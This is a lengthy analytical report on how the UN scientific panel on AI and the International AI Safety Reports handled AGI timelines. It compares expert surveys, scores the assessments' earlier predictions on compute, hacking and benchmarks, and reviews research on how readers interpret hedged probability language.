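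He said decision-makers should choose policies that work whichever scenario comes true, a conclusion the report leaves implicit. He added that societies are not prepared for the fast scenario. He also connected the pace of progress to inequality, which takes up much of the UN report. If AI soon reaches a plateau, other countries can catch up with the leaders. If it keeps growing exponentially, the gap is likely to widen, and the gap in economic and military power may widen with it. Officials who care mainly about their country's access to AI therefore also need a view of the trajectory, but the report's sections on the "AI divide" discuss computing power, talent and languages without making this connection.

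In the United Nations transcript, Bengio also said that economists usually disagree about AI's effects because they expect the technology to develop in different ways. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's own footnote, which attributes most of the disagreement to what economists expect within a given scenario. Bengio may have been thinking of conversations with economists, while the footnote is based on a survey. The difference matters to officials because a better forecast of AI would settle much of the economic argument if Bengio is right, but little of it if the footnote is right.

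Ressa said the report contained the minimum on which everyone on the panel agreed, and called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that a group of 40 scientists builds towards the centre rather than drifting towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

Suppose the members' private estimates of the chance of AGI by 2035 ran from 5% to 80%, with a median of 30% (these numbers are invented). A report that gave a floor, stating only what everyone accepted, could say that the chance was at least 5%. A report that gave the centre of opinion would say 30%, which the most sceptical members would find too high. The panel's notice lets members disagree with individual points, which fits the second method better. Under either method, a rule requiring more evidence for contested claims would work against claims that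 AI will soon plateau as well as against early dates for AGI. Ressa's "floor" is therefore a safe description only if the members disagreed mostly about how alarmed to be.

She also said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". That agreement is an achievement for 40 people who, by her account, wrote the report in about a month and a half. But it is harder to reconcile with a mandate to document disagreements, since an official would also like to know where the scientists disagreed.

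The official statements were more urgent than the report but no more specific about dates. The United Nations (2026) quoted Ressa in its press release as saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The panel had written more cautiously in the report that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio stayed closer to the report, saying that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Guterres said that the cost of waiting was rising. None of them mentioned AGI or said how much time governments might have.

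An AFP reporter asked whether the panel should go further, because the IPCC had spent decades explaining climate science without persuading governments to do enough. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that facts and preferences distort each other when people mix them, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. This is a good reason for the panel to avoid recommending policies, but it doesn't justify avoiding forecasts, because a probability that AGI will exist by a certain year is a claim about the world, even if nobody can make it with much confidence.

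Ressa said that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder ones, a remark that applies to her own panel's text. She hoped that putting shared evidence before every government at once would help.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also plans to issue shorter thematic briefs on pressing issues as they arise. It has named subjects including the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, the law and financial markets, but not how soon AI might match people at most cognitive work. The list is open-ended, however, and the panel has promised that its later work will "chart the trajectories" of AI.

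## Did the reports represent the spread of expert opinion fairly?

Neither series of assessments told governments when most experts expect AGI, or what share expect it soon. Several research groups have asked experts directly. Their results show how widely opinions range and, less reliably, how many people hold each view, so readers can use them to check phrases such as "some experts".

### What the surveys found

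Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported what they believed was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. In October 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 people who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder standard than AGI because it includes physical work and a cost requirement, so a respondent's date for AGI should be the same or earlier.

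The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Each respondent gave three points, such as the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year the average reached 50%, not the median expert's answer. Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The average also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. A 10% chance by 2027 could mean that every respondent gave 10%, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest saw no chance.

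The same project surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, 10% of the people invited replied, and the 50% date was 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016. The survey team thought it had probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that supplied the sample.

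For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. A survey with more company staff might well have produced an earlier date, but it would also have given more weight to people with a commercial interest in the answer.

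In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave new AGI forecasts from a panel that the institute questions repeatedly. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, the experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

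| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,714 researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 774 researchers in the same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Researchers in the December 2024 survey (Portfolio) | Every task | 2042 |
| Researchers in the same survey | Every occupation | 2098 |
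| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

Smaller groups have given much earlier dates. Participants in a forecasting exercise on AI progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22% thought such AI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small and may not be typical, but the poll shows how much an easier definition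 could matter, since researchers who think AGI already exists might still have given 2042 for machines that do everything better and more cheaply.

### How the wording moves the date

Definitions explain only part of the difference. Grace and colleagues randomly chose half of their respondents and asked them how likely high-level machine intelligence was within a given number of years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance of the same event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Counting from 2023, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057, and the second group's after 17 years, in 2040. Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, so the researchers gave the two equal weight and got 2047.

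The difference between tasks and occupations is stranger, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Respondents nevertheless put the automation of all occupations 69 years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain this but suggested several possible causes. Before giving the later date, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were asked only when the machines would be feasible.

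The change between surveys also looks less reliable when compared with answers to more specific questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the average date for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved by one year. Researchers may have learned something about AI in general that changed their long-range view more than their short-range one, but answers about a distant and abstract event may also vary a lot from one survey to the next.

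Governments can still use the surveys, but anyone quoting one date should also quote the question asked, and preferably the date that the other wording produced.

### How the reports' phrases compare

Several contributors to the interim report knew the 2023 survey well. Grace and colleagues list Bengio, Stephen Casper of the writing group and Balaraman Ravindran of the advisory panel among the participants who agreed to be named, and they thank Sören Mindermann for his help. The interim report cited the survey for the claim that "a subset of researchers" now expected AI agents sooner. That is true however large the subset is, but the phrase suggests that a few people changed their minds, when the survey had found a 13-year shift in the combined forecast of a large sample.

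The results of the December 2024 survey came out after all the assessments published so far, so none of them could have used it. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecasts also appeared too late for the 2026 Safety Report, which cited the institute's forecasts on narrower questions. They came out only weeks before the UN panel's first report.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, did print survey figures in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which is not one of the scientific assessments. The report placed the 2047 date, and a 25% chance by the early 2030s, next to more optimistic forecasts from company leaders, including five to ten years from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In three sentences, it shows that company leaders expect AGI much sooner than researchers in general do. But the figures can mislead, because ITU defined AGI by cognitive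 tasks and then gave a date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. It also left out the 2116 date.

The panel's first year of results can be roughly compared with the slow, rapid and extremely rapid futures in the Safety Reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI collapses years of research into days or weeks, and 28% to slow progress, in which it remains a helpful assistant. That leaves 49% for moderate progress. A reader of the post objected that it misreported the answers, so the percentages may be wrong. If they are even roughly right, the most common view was that progress would be moderate, a possibility the interim report's highlights had left out.

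The Cybernews poll also measured disagreement over whether current methods can reach AGI, which the interim report had not quantified. According to Playtech, 52% of the researchers thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Many of those who thought a breakthrough was necessary must have expected it soon, because two-thirds of the sample thought AGI would exist within five years or already did. At least 18% therefore held both views. The interim report had mentioned only that a necessary breakthrough could take many years.

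Saying only that experts disagree also leaves out how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across forecasts on many questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from individuals' uncertainty about their own answers. It is more accurate to picture many experts leaning one way while giving the other outcome a fair chance, but readers of the interim report could easily picture two camps, each sure of its own forecast.

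### What "some experts" can hide

The sentence "Some experts think AGI by 2030 is very unlikely, while others consider it as likely as not" can be true of fields with very different average forecasts. Suppose sceptics give AGI by 2030 a 2% chance and everyone else gives it 50%. If 90% of a field's experts are sceptics, the average forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. If only 10% are sceptics, it is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 50%, or 45.2%.

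A government could reasonably act differently in the two cases. If a precaution is worth funding only when the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 20%, a finance ministry that trusted the average would fund it in the second field but not in the first. Officials who have only the sentence have to guess how many sceptics there are, perhaps by counting the experts they have met or seen on television.

The two averages also don't show how divided the experts are. A 6.8% average would be the same if every expert gave 6.8%, and then there would be no dispute to investigate. In the divided field, it would make sense to ask what the 10% know or believe that the others don't. An assessment would have to report both the average and the split to be fair to the experts and useful to the ministry.

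### Is the average worth knowing?

Even when the individual forecasts are known, there is no agreed way to combine them. If half the experts say 2% and half say 50%, the ordinary average is 26%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 1 then combine to 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The ministry's threshold of 20% lies between the two results, so whether the government acted would depend on the method used, which officials might never hear about.

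Large samples also improve forecasts less than their size suggests, because respondents read the same papers, try the same models and watch the same trends, so their errors are not independent. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average error for *n* people is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of one person. With a correlation of 0.5, an invented but not extreme figure, the average of 1,714 researchers is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Adding another thousand respondents would give officials a more precise measure of what researchers believe, but would hardly improve the estimate of when AGI will arrive.

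Survey results also depend on who answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reviewed an earlier survey of 170 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Seventy-two of them came from a conference on AGI, the group with the highest response rate, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it more achievable than their colleagues do. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by describing their survey vaguely in the invitation and offering respondents $50. They looked for signs that the people who replied were unusual and found none that would change the results much. But 85% of those invited did not reply, and the checks cannot show what they thought.

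The weakest point may be the experts' skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues noted that specialists often forecast badly, and that their own respondents' answers were too far apart for many of them to be nearly right. They also argued that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when the errors point in different directions, which depends on how independent the guesses are.

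Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so governments can't yet use forecasting records to decide which timeline to trust. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about AGI if one of them thinks the tests measure little that matters.

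### Was the balance wrong?

A broader version of Ciarán Seoighe's complaint about the interim report's tone is that assessments give too much room to speculative dangers such as loss of control. Some survey evidence supports this criticism. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

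But the same researchers did not dismiss the extreme risks. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A person can reasonably worry most about deepfakes, which are already here, and still want governments to prepare for a risk that large.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* seems to have given each risk a proportionate amount of space. Its 27-page chapter on risks devotes about three pages to loss of control, about the same to fake content and disinformation together, and about the same to risks to jobs. A reader who came away thinking mainly about runaway AI would have done so because of the severity of the subject or the press, not the number of pages.

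Others have worried about the opposite error. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that policymakers should not wait for proof before acting. Their argument also applies to an assessment that repeatedly calls the timing of a danger uncertain, because this gives readers a reason to wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, argued that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI appeared in the late 2020s. Language models drafted most of that review under human direction and checking, so it is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as an independent expert opinion.

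This criticism is strongest on the automation of AI research. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The interim report had only one paragraph on the subject, which was too little to inform officials about a possibility that many researchers took seriously. The later Safety Reports covered it more fully.

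Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had criticised the chair's final say. That power matters more because Bengio, the chair, had publicly taken a side on how dangerous AI might be, and because the interim report relied on his own paper for one side of the scaling dispute. Readers might naturally expect a tilt towards early AGI dates and large risks.

None of the sixteen writers was listed as working for a leading AI developer. If academics are more sceptical about explosive progress than company researchers, as Field and colleagues found, this choice of writers may have made the text favour forecasts of slower progress. The senior advisers included both Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is known for criticising exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

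In his foreword, Bengio responded in advance to concerns of this sort. He wrote that the team had tried to treat disagreement with "intellectual honesty", that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", and that a first attempt had no doubt missed some perspectives. Independence from ministers is a good answer to suspicions of political interference, but it doesn't answer criticism of the chair, because the less say a government has, the more the result depends on the person it appointed. The chair could have answered that criticism better by publishing how the writers themselves divided on the main questions, which would not have required changes to the text.

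### Should they have printed probabilities?

The case for leaving probabilities out is that no method of forecasting AGI has been proven. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts, since AGI has not arrived on any widely accepted definition. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, along with tests that quickly become too easy and a shortage of independent checks on influential models. A date such as 2047 looks like a measurement, and officials may plan around it without knowing that the researchers would have got 2057 or 2040 if they had asked only one version of the question. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

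That is good advice for contingency plans, but governments still need probabilities to set budgets. Nor does it justify leaving out survey results, because an assessment can report them without endorsing them. Both series did this with forecasts on other subjects, even though no one has a proven method for forecasting those either.

False precision is a real danger, but a report can easily guard against it by printing 2047 and 2116 together, with a sentence on how the questions differed. Seeing both would make it very hard for readers to trust either date too much. Adding the 10% chance by 2027 would show that the same researchers did not rule out a very early arrival. A vague phrase like "some experts" does not solve the problem, because each official who reads it has to guess a number privately, and nobody can correct that guess.

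The reports were right not to give a probability of their own, because it would have carried the authority of a hundred experts without enough evidence to support it. They represented the range of opinion fairly and showed little sign of favouring one side. But they did not tell governments how opinion was distributed within that range, although a paragraph on a survey in the interim report's reference list could have filled part of the gap.

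## How have the assessments' statements about the future held up?

The assessments made few checkable predictions. Most of these are about computing power, test scores or electricity, and only some have a deadline. The interim report of May 2024 also listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Because the list described AI in 2024, later events can't make it wrong, but they show how quickly it went out of date, which mattered to any official still relying on it in 2026.

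The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Self-reported" means that the evidence comes mainly from companies that build the models.

| Statement | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, some models will use 40 to 100 times the training compute of the largest 2023 models | May 2024 | The largest known run used about 10 times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or 24 times that of GPT-4, on Epoch AI's estimates | Unconfirmed |
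| The same, at roughly 100 times | January 2025 | As above | Unconfirmed |
| AI will need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 | May 2024 | The year is not over | Too early |
| No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated cyber tasks | May 2024 | Models found and exploited unknown flaws in major software (largely self-reported); an independent test followed | Out of date by April 2026 |
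| AI cannot reliably avoid false statements | May 2024 | The UN panel still listed this as a weakness | Still true in July 2026 |
| AI cannot do useful robotic tasks such as housework | May 2024 | The UN panel still listed physical systems as a weakness | Probably still true in July 2026 |
| AI cannot develop entirely novel complex ideas | May 2024 | AI has a growing role in mathematics papers and finds flaws that experts missed | Doubtful, with no agreed test |
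| Median forecast: AI solves 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | February 2026 | 88% in 2026 on a set that includes harder problems | Too slow |
| Progress to 2030 could plateau, slow, stay steady or accelerate | February 2026 | Any outcome fits | Cannot be scored |
| AI agents will "soon" do tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if the trend continues | July 2026 | No deadline | Cannot be scored |

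### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it from hardware and training time when it knows them, and otherwise from test scores. The calculations below use its figures for three models from 2023. The last column uses Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026.

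| 2023 model | Estimated FLOP | 40 times | 100 times | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 24 |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 50 |

Whether models have reached the projected range depends on the baseline. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* named Inflection-2 as the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget. xAI's Grok-3 had already reached the range by that measure in February 2025, with 46 times as much compute as Inflection-2. But the projection referred to the "most compute-intensive" models, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both used more compute than Inflection-2. Grok 4 falls well short of 40 times either one. The report's summary also defines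 the baseline as models "published in 2023", while its main text says "currently published". This makes no difference on Epoch's figures, because none of the models it has estimated from the first months of 2024 used more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

These estimates are rough, and Epoch labels those for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra low-precision. When Epoch tried its test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra's true figure were lower by that factor, Grok 4 would have used 22 times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, still short of the range.

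Apart from informal guesses, no one has published an estimate of the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, so the projection may have come true without outsiders knowing. Developers probably had the hardware for it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reported that a single site could do that many each month in December 2025, and expected the Colossus 2 site to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. Forty times the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra equals about 95 GPT-4 runs. At 40 runs a month, one data centre could do that in about ten weeks and reach 100 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra in about six months.

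Companies also had reasons to use their computers for work other than very large training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI explains that developers spend a lot of compute on experiments to find which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, adds that a company wants to be sure of its methods before it pays for a very large run. A company that works this way could improve its models for a year or two without a record-breaking run.

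The later January 2025 projection of roughly 100 times is harder to meet. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the baseline, it requires a training run ten times as large as the largest known one.

A forecast that only companies can check is of limited use to governments. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a better question. It covers whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027, so it has a fixed threshold and deadline and doesn't depend on which 2023 model was largest. Someone must still disclose or estimate the compute to resolve it, and the same is true of Epoch AI's extrapolation that about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would exist by the start of 2027.

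### Hacking

The interim report found that AI systems in May 2024 could break into a highly insecure website but appeared unable to carry out multi-step cyberattacks that required planning. It said that better planning could let AI find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale without direct human guidance. This statement gave no date or probability, but it anticipated later developments well.

By April 2026, 23 months later, the finding about current systems was out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described what happened when developers tested preview versions of new models, in an account that centres on Anthropic's Mythos:

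- In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, a model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data.
- In FFmpeg, software that processes video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- Starting from published flaws in the core of Linux, a model wrote reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

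The panel also cited CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best models scored 83.1% on its 1,507 tasks, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier. Much of this evidence appears to be self-reported by the developers and their partners in a defensive programme. The flaws are easier to trust than a company's test score because the software's maintainers can check each one. Firefox had 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

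An independent result followed in November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a controlled test in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw because a patch shows roughly where the flaw is. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so restricting access to the leading closed models does not remove the risk.

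There is less evidence that these abilities have changed daily life. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, linked to Epoch data at a web address that describes cyber incidents as flat since Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. An official who judged AI by the number of incidents could easily have missed how much its abilities had grown.

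### Truthfulness, housework and new ideas

The other items on the 2024 list have lasted better. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still named factual accuracy as a limitation, and explained why it is hard to fix. A language model learns ways to change a sentence that keep it fluent, such as replacing one person's name with another, and many of these changes make a true sentence false. But the 2024 statement that AI could not "reliably" avoid falsehoods did not specify an acceptable error rate. A model that was wrong once in ten thousand answers might or might not count as reliable, so critics and enthusiasts could both claim to be right for years.

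The panel also named interaction with physical systems as a continuing weakness and placed the integration of AI and robotics in the medium term. The 2024 statement is therefore probably still true, though the evidence is weaker than for hacking because the panel gave no results for household robots. This item would be the easiest on the list to test, since an assessor could give a robot ten ordinary chores in an unfamiliar home and count how many it finished.

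"Developing entirely novel complex ideas" is the hardest item to judge. Finding a flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years is a discovery, but hardly a complex idea. High scores on mathematics tests don't settle it either, because whoever wrote each problem had an answer in mind. Stewart's report that AI has a growing role in mathematics publications is more relevant, but authors may use AI for anything from checking a proof to suggesting one. By late 2026 it would be unsafe to tell an official either that AI can't do this or that experts agree it can.

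### Forecasts from the later reports

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 included a forecast by experts that AI would score 75% on the undergraduate problems in FrontierMath, a public test, by 2030. The UN panel reported a score of 88% for 2026 on the test's first three tiers, which also include graduate and research-level problems. The score on the undergraduate problems alone was presumably at least as high, so the experts underestimated the pace of progress by about four years. This one miss doesn't show that their other forecasts are wrong.

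The 2026 report's extrapolation for software tasks also looks slow, although it can't be checked until 2030. It has task length doubling every seven months, which gives 58-hour tasks at the start of that year. METR, the research organisation that made the time-horizon measurements, has found faster doubling recently. Nobody knows which rate will hold, but at the 4.6 months in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's chart, the figure would be about 690 hours (17 working weeks), or twelve times as long.

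The panel could easily have set a deadline for its forecast that agents will "soon" complete tasks of days or weeks. If the best agents could do an eight-hour task when the report came out in July 2026, and task length doubled every four to seven months, as the panel estimated, they would reach a 40-hour task in nine to sixteen months. The panel could have written "by the end of 2027, if the trend continues", and readers could then have checked the forecast against that date.

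One warning in the February report has held up well, although it concerns measurement and not speed. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the report described an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results alone can't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

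### Why "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" can't be scored

No event could count against the interim report's sentence about the three speeds. The speeds cover every case except AI getting worse, and the report does not specify what to measure, over what period, or where one speed ends and the next begins. The sentence also reports opinion, so it stays true whatever AI does later. The 2026 version has an end date, but the wording that Computer Weekly quotes still allows for everything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration.

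A testable forecast of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress needs a measure, a deadline, boundaries between the categories and a probability for each. The report already cited a suitable measure, GPQA, which is a set of graduate-level science questions. It could have defined slow progress as a best published score below 60% on GPQA's hardest subset by mid-2026, rapid progress as 60 to 85%, and extremely rapid progress as anything higher.

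Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they take the probability the forecast gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The sum of the squares is the score, which ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models now answer around 95% of the questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023.

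| Forecast | Slow | Rapid | Extremely rapid | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.46 |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.78 |
| No opinion | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 0.67 |

For the moderate forecast, the sum is 0.2² + 0.5² + (0.3 − 1)², or 0.78. This forecast did worse than having no opinion, which can happen on a single question and is one reason to ask many. A sceptic could also reasonably object that a science quiz doesn't measure what AI lacks, but she would have to object before the result and name a test she would accept. Governments would learn a lot from her choice of test.

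### The slow and fast camps

Test scores have been more consistent with the views of people who expected rapid progress. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, which Bogaart and colleagues described as higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Bengio had told reporters in July that companies could hit a wall the next month, but the index showed no sign of one by November. However, Epoch AI changed the index's method that month, so the score of 174 may not be comparable with scores it published earlier.

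The best evidence for those who expected slower progress comes from practical work. Sceptics predicted that systems would do very well on tests but fall short in practical work, and the result of the trial at Epoch fits that prediction. However, the trial was a small sample from one organisation, and its pass-or-fail standard hides how close the models came. The models' weaknesses in factual accuracy and physical tasks also support the sceptics' view.

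Neither side of the dispute over scaling has clearly won. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet people did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This supports the view that size alone is not enough. But progress continued without a rare breakthrough, because developers found gains in better training methods and in letting models reason for longer before they answer. The interim report did not define the "moderate" innovations that one side expected or the "significant" ones that the other thought necessary, so whether these improvements count as one or the other is partly a matter of labels.

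The computing inputs to AI have grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These trends give little support to a forecast that investment would soon largely stop, but they don't show how much each extra unit of computing improves AI's abilities.

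The scores above can't show when AGI will arrive. Fast progress in mathematics and hacking has not disproved the forecasts of researchers whose median falls in the 2040s, and people who expect AGI by 2030 could still be right. Even a missed date would prove little by itself. For example, a forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 also gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

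## What do readers, and officials in particular, take from hedged statements?

No published experiment appears to have tested what officials, or any other readers, conclude from the AI assessments' sentences about future progress. The closest evidence comes from experiments on climate reports, military plans, official statistics and health news. Two of these studies tested national security officials, but most participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to ministers and civil servants.

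A hedged statement can express at least three kinds of uncertainty, and readers respond to them differently:

- A range puts numbers on the uncertainty around an estimate, as in "a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047".
- Missing knowledge is something researchers haven't found out, such as how to estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive.
- Open disagreement means that experts hold conflicting views, as in the interim report's sentence about the three speeds of progress.

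*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) distinguishes technical uncertainty from deficient uncertainty, which is missing knowledge, and consensus uncertainty, which is disagreement among experts. On AGI, the assessments relied almost entirely on the last two.

### Words for probability

The IPCC's likelihood terms are probably the most studied hedges. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published a study in which laypeople in 24 countries read eight sentences from the IPCC's fourth assessment. As *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes it, each sentence contained "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors had meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and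 too high for "very unlikely".

Showing readers numerical probabilities reduced misreading, but only partly. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, says that 27% of about 10,000 people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers. Where the numbers appear also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites earlier work by Budescu's group in which access to a conversion table only slightly reduced misreading. An assessment should therefore print the range in the sentence itself, so that readers don't have to look it up.

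The pull towards the middle could make AGI seem nearer or further away, depending on the word, so vague wording can raise concern about a small risk as well as dampen concern. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that readers move every probability a third of the way to 50%. If a panel called AGI by 2030 "very unlikely" and meant 5%, readers would take it to mean 20%. If the panel used a phrase that meant 95% for AGI by 2100, they would take it to mean 80%.

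Readers in the study were asked what the authors meant, so their answers can't show what they themselves believed or would do. Officials may also read more carefully than the public. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But an official who misreads "likely" without realizing it has no reason to object. Another IPCC author, Shreekant Gupta, told the same reporters that the panel should consider the study carefully.

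International readership makes the problem worse. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did, and varied more from person to person. According to *Verbal probabilities*, interpretations also depend on context, including how severe the consequences would be. Readers might therefore assign different probabilities to a "possible" slowdown in AI and a "possible" loss of control.

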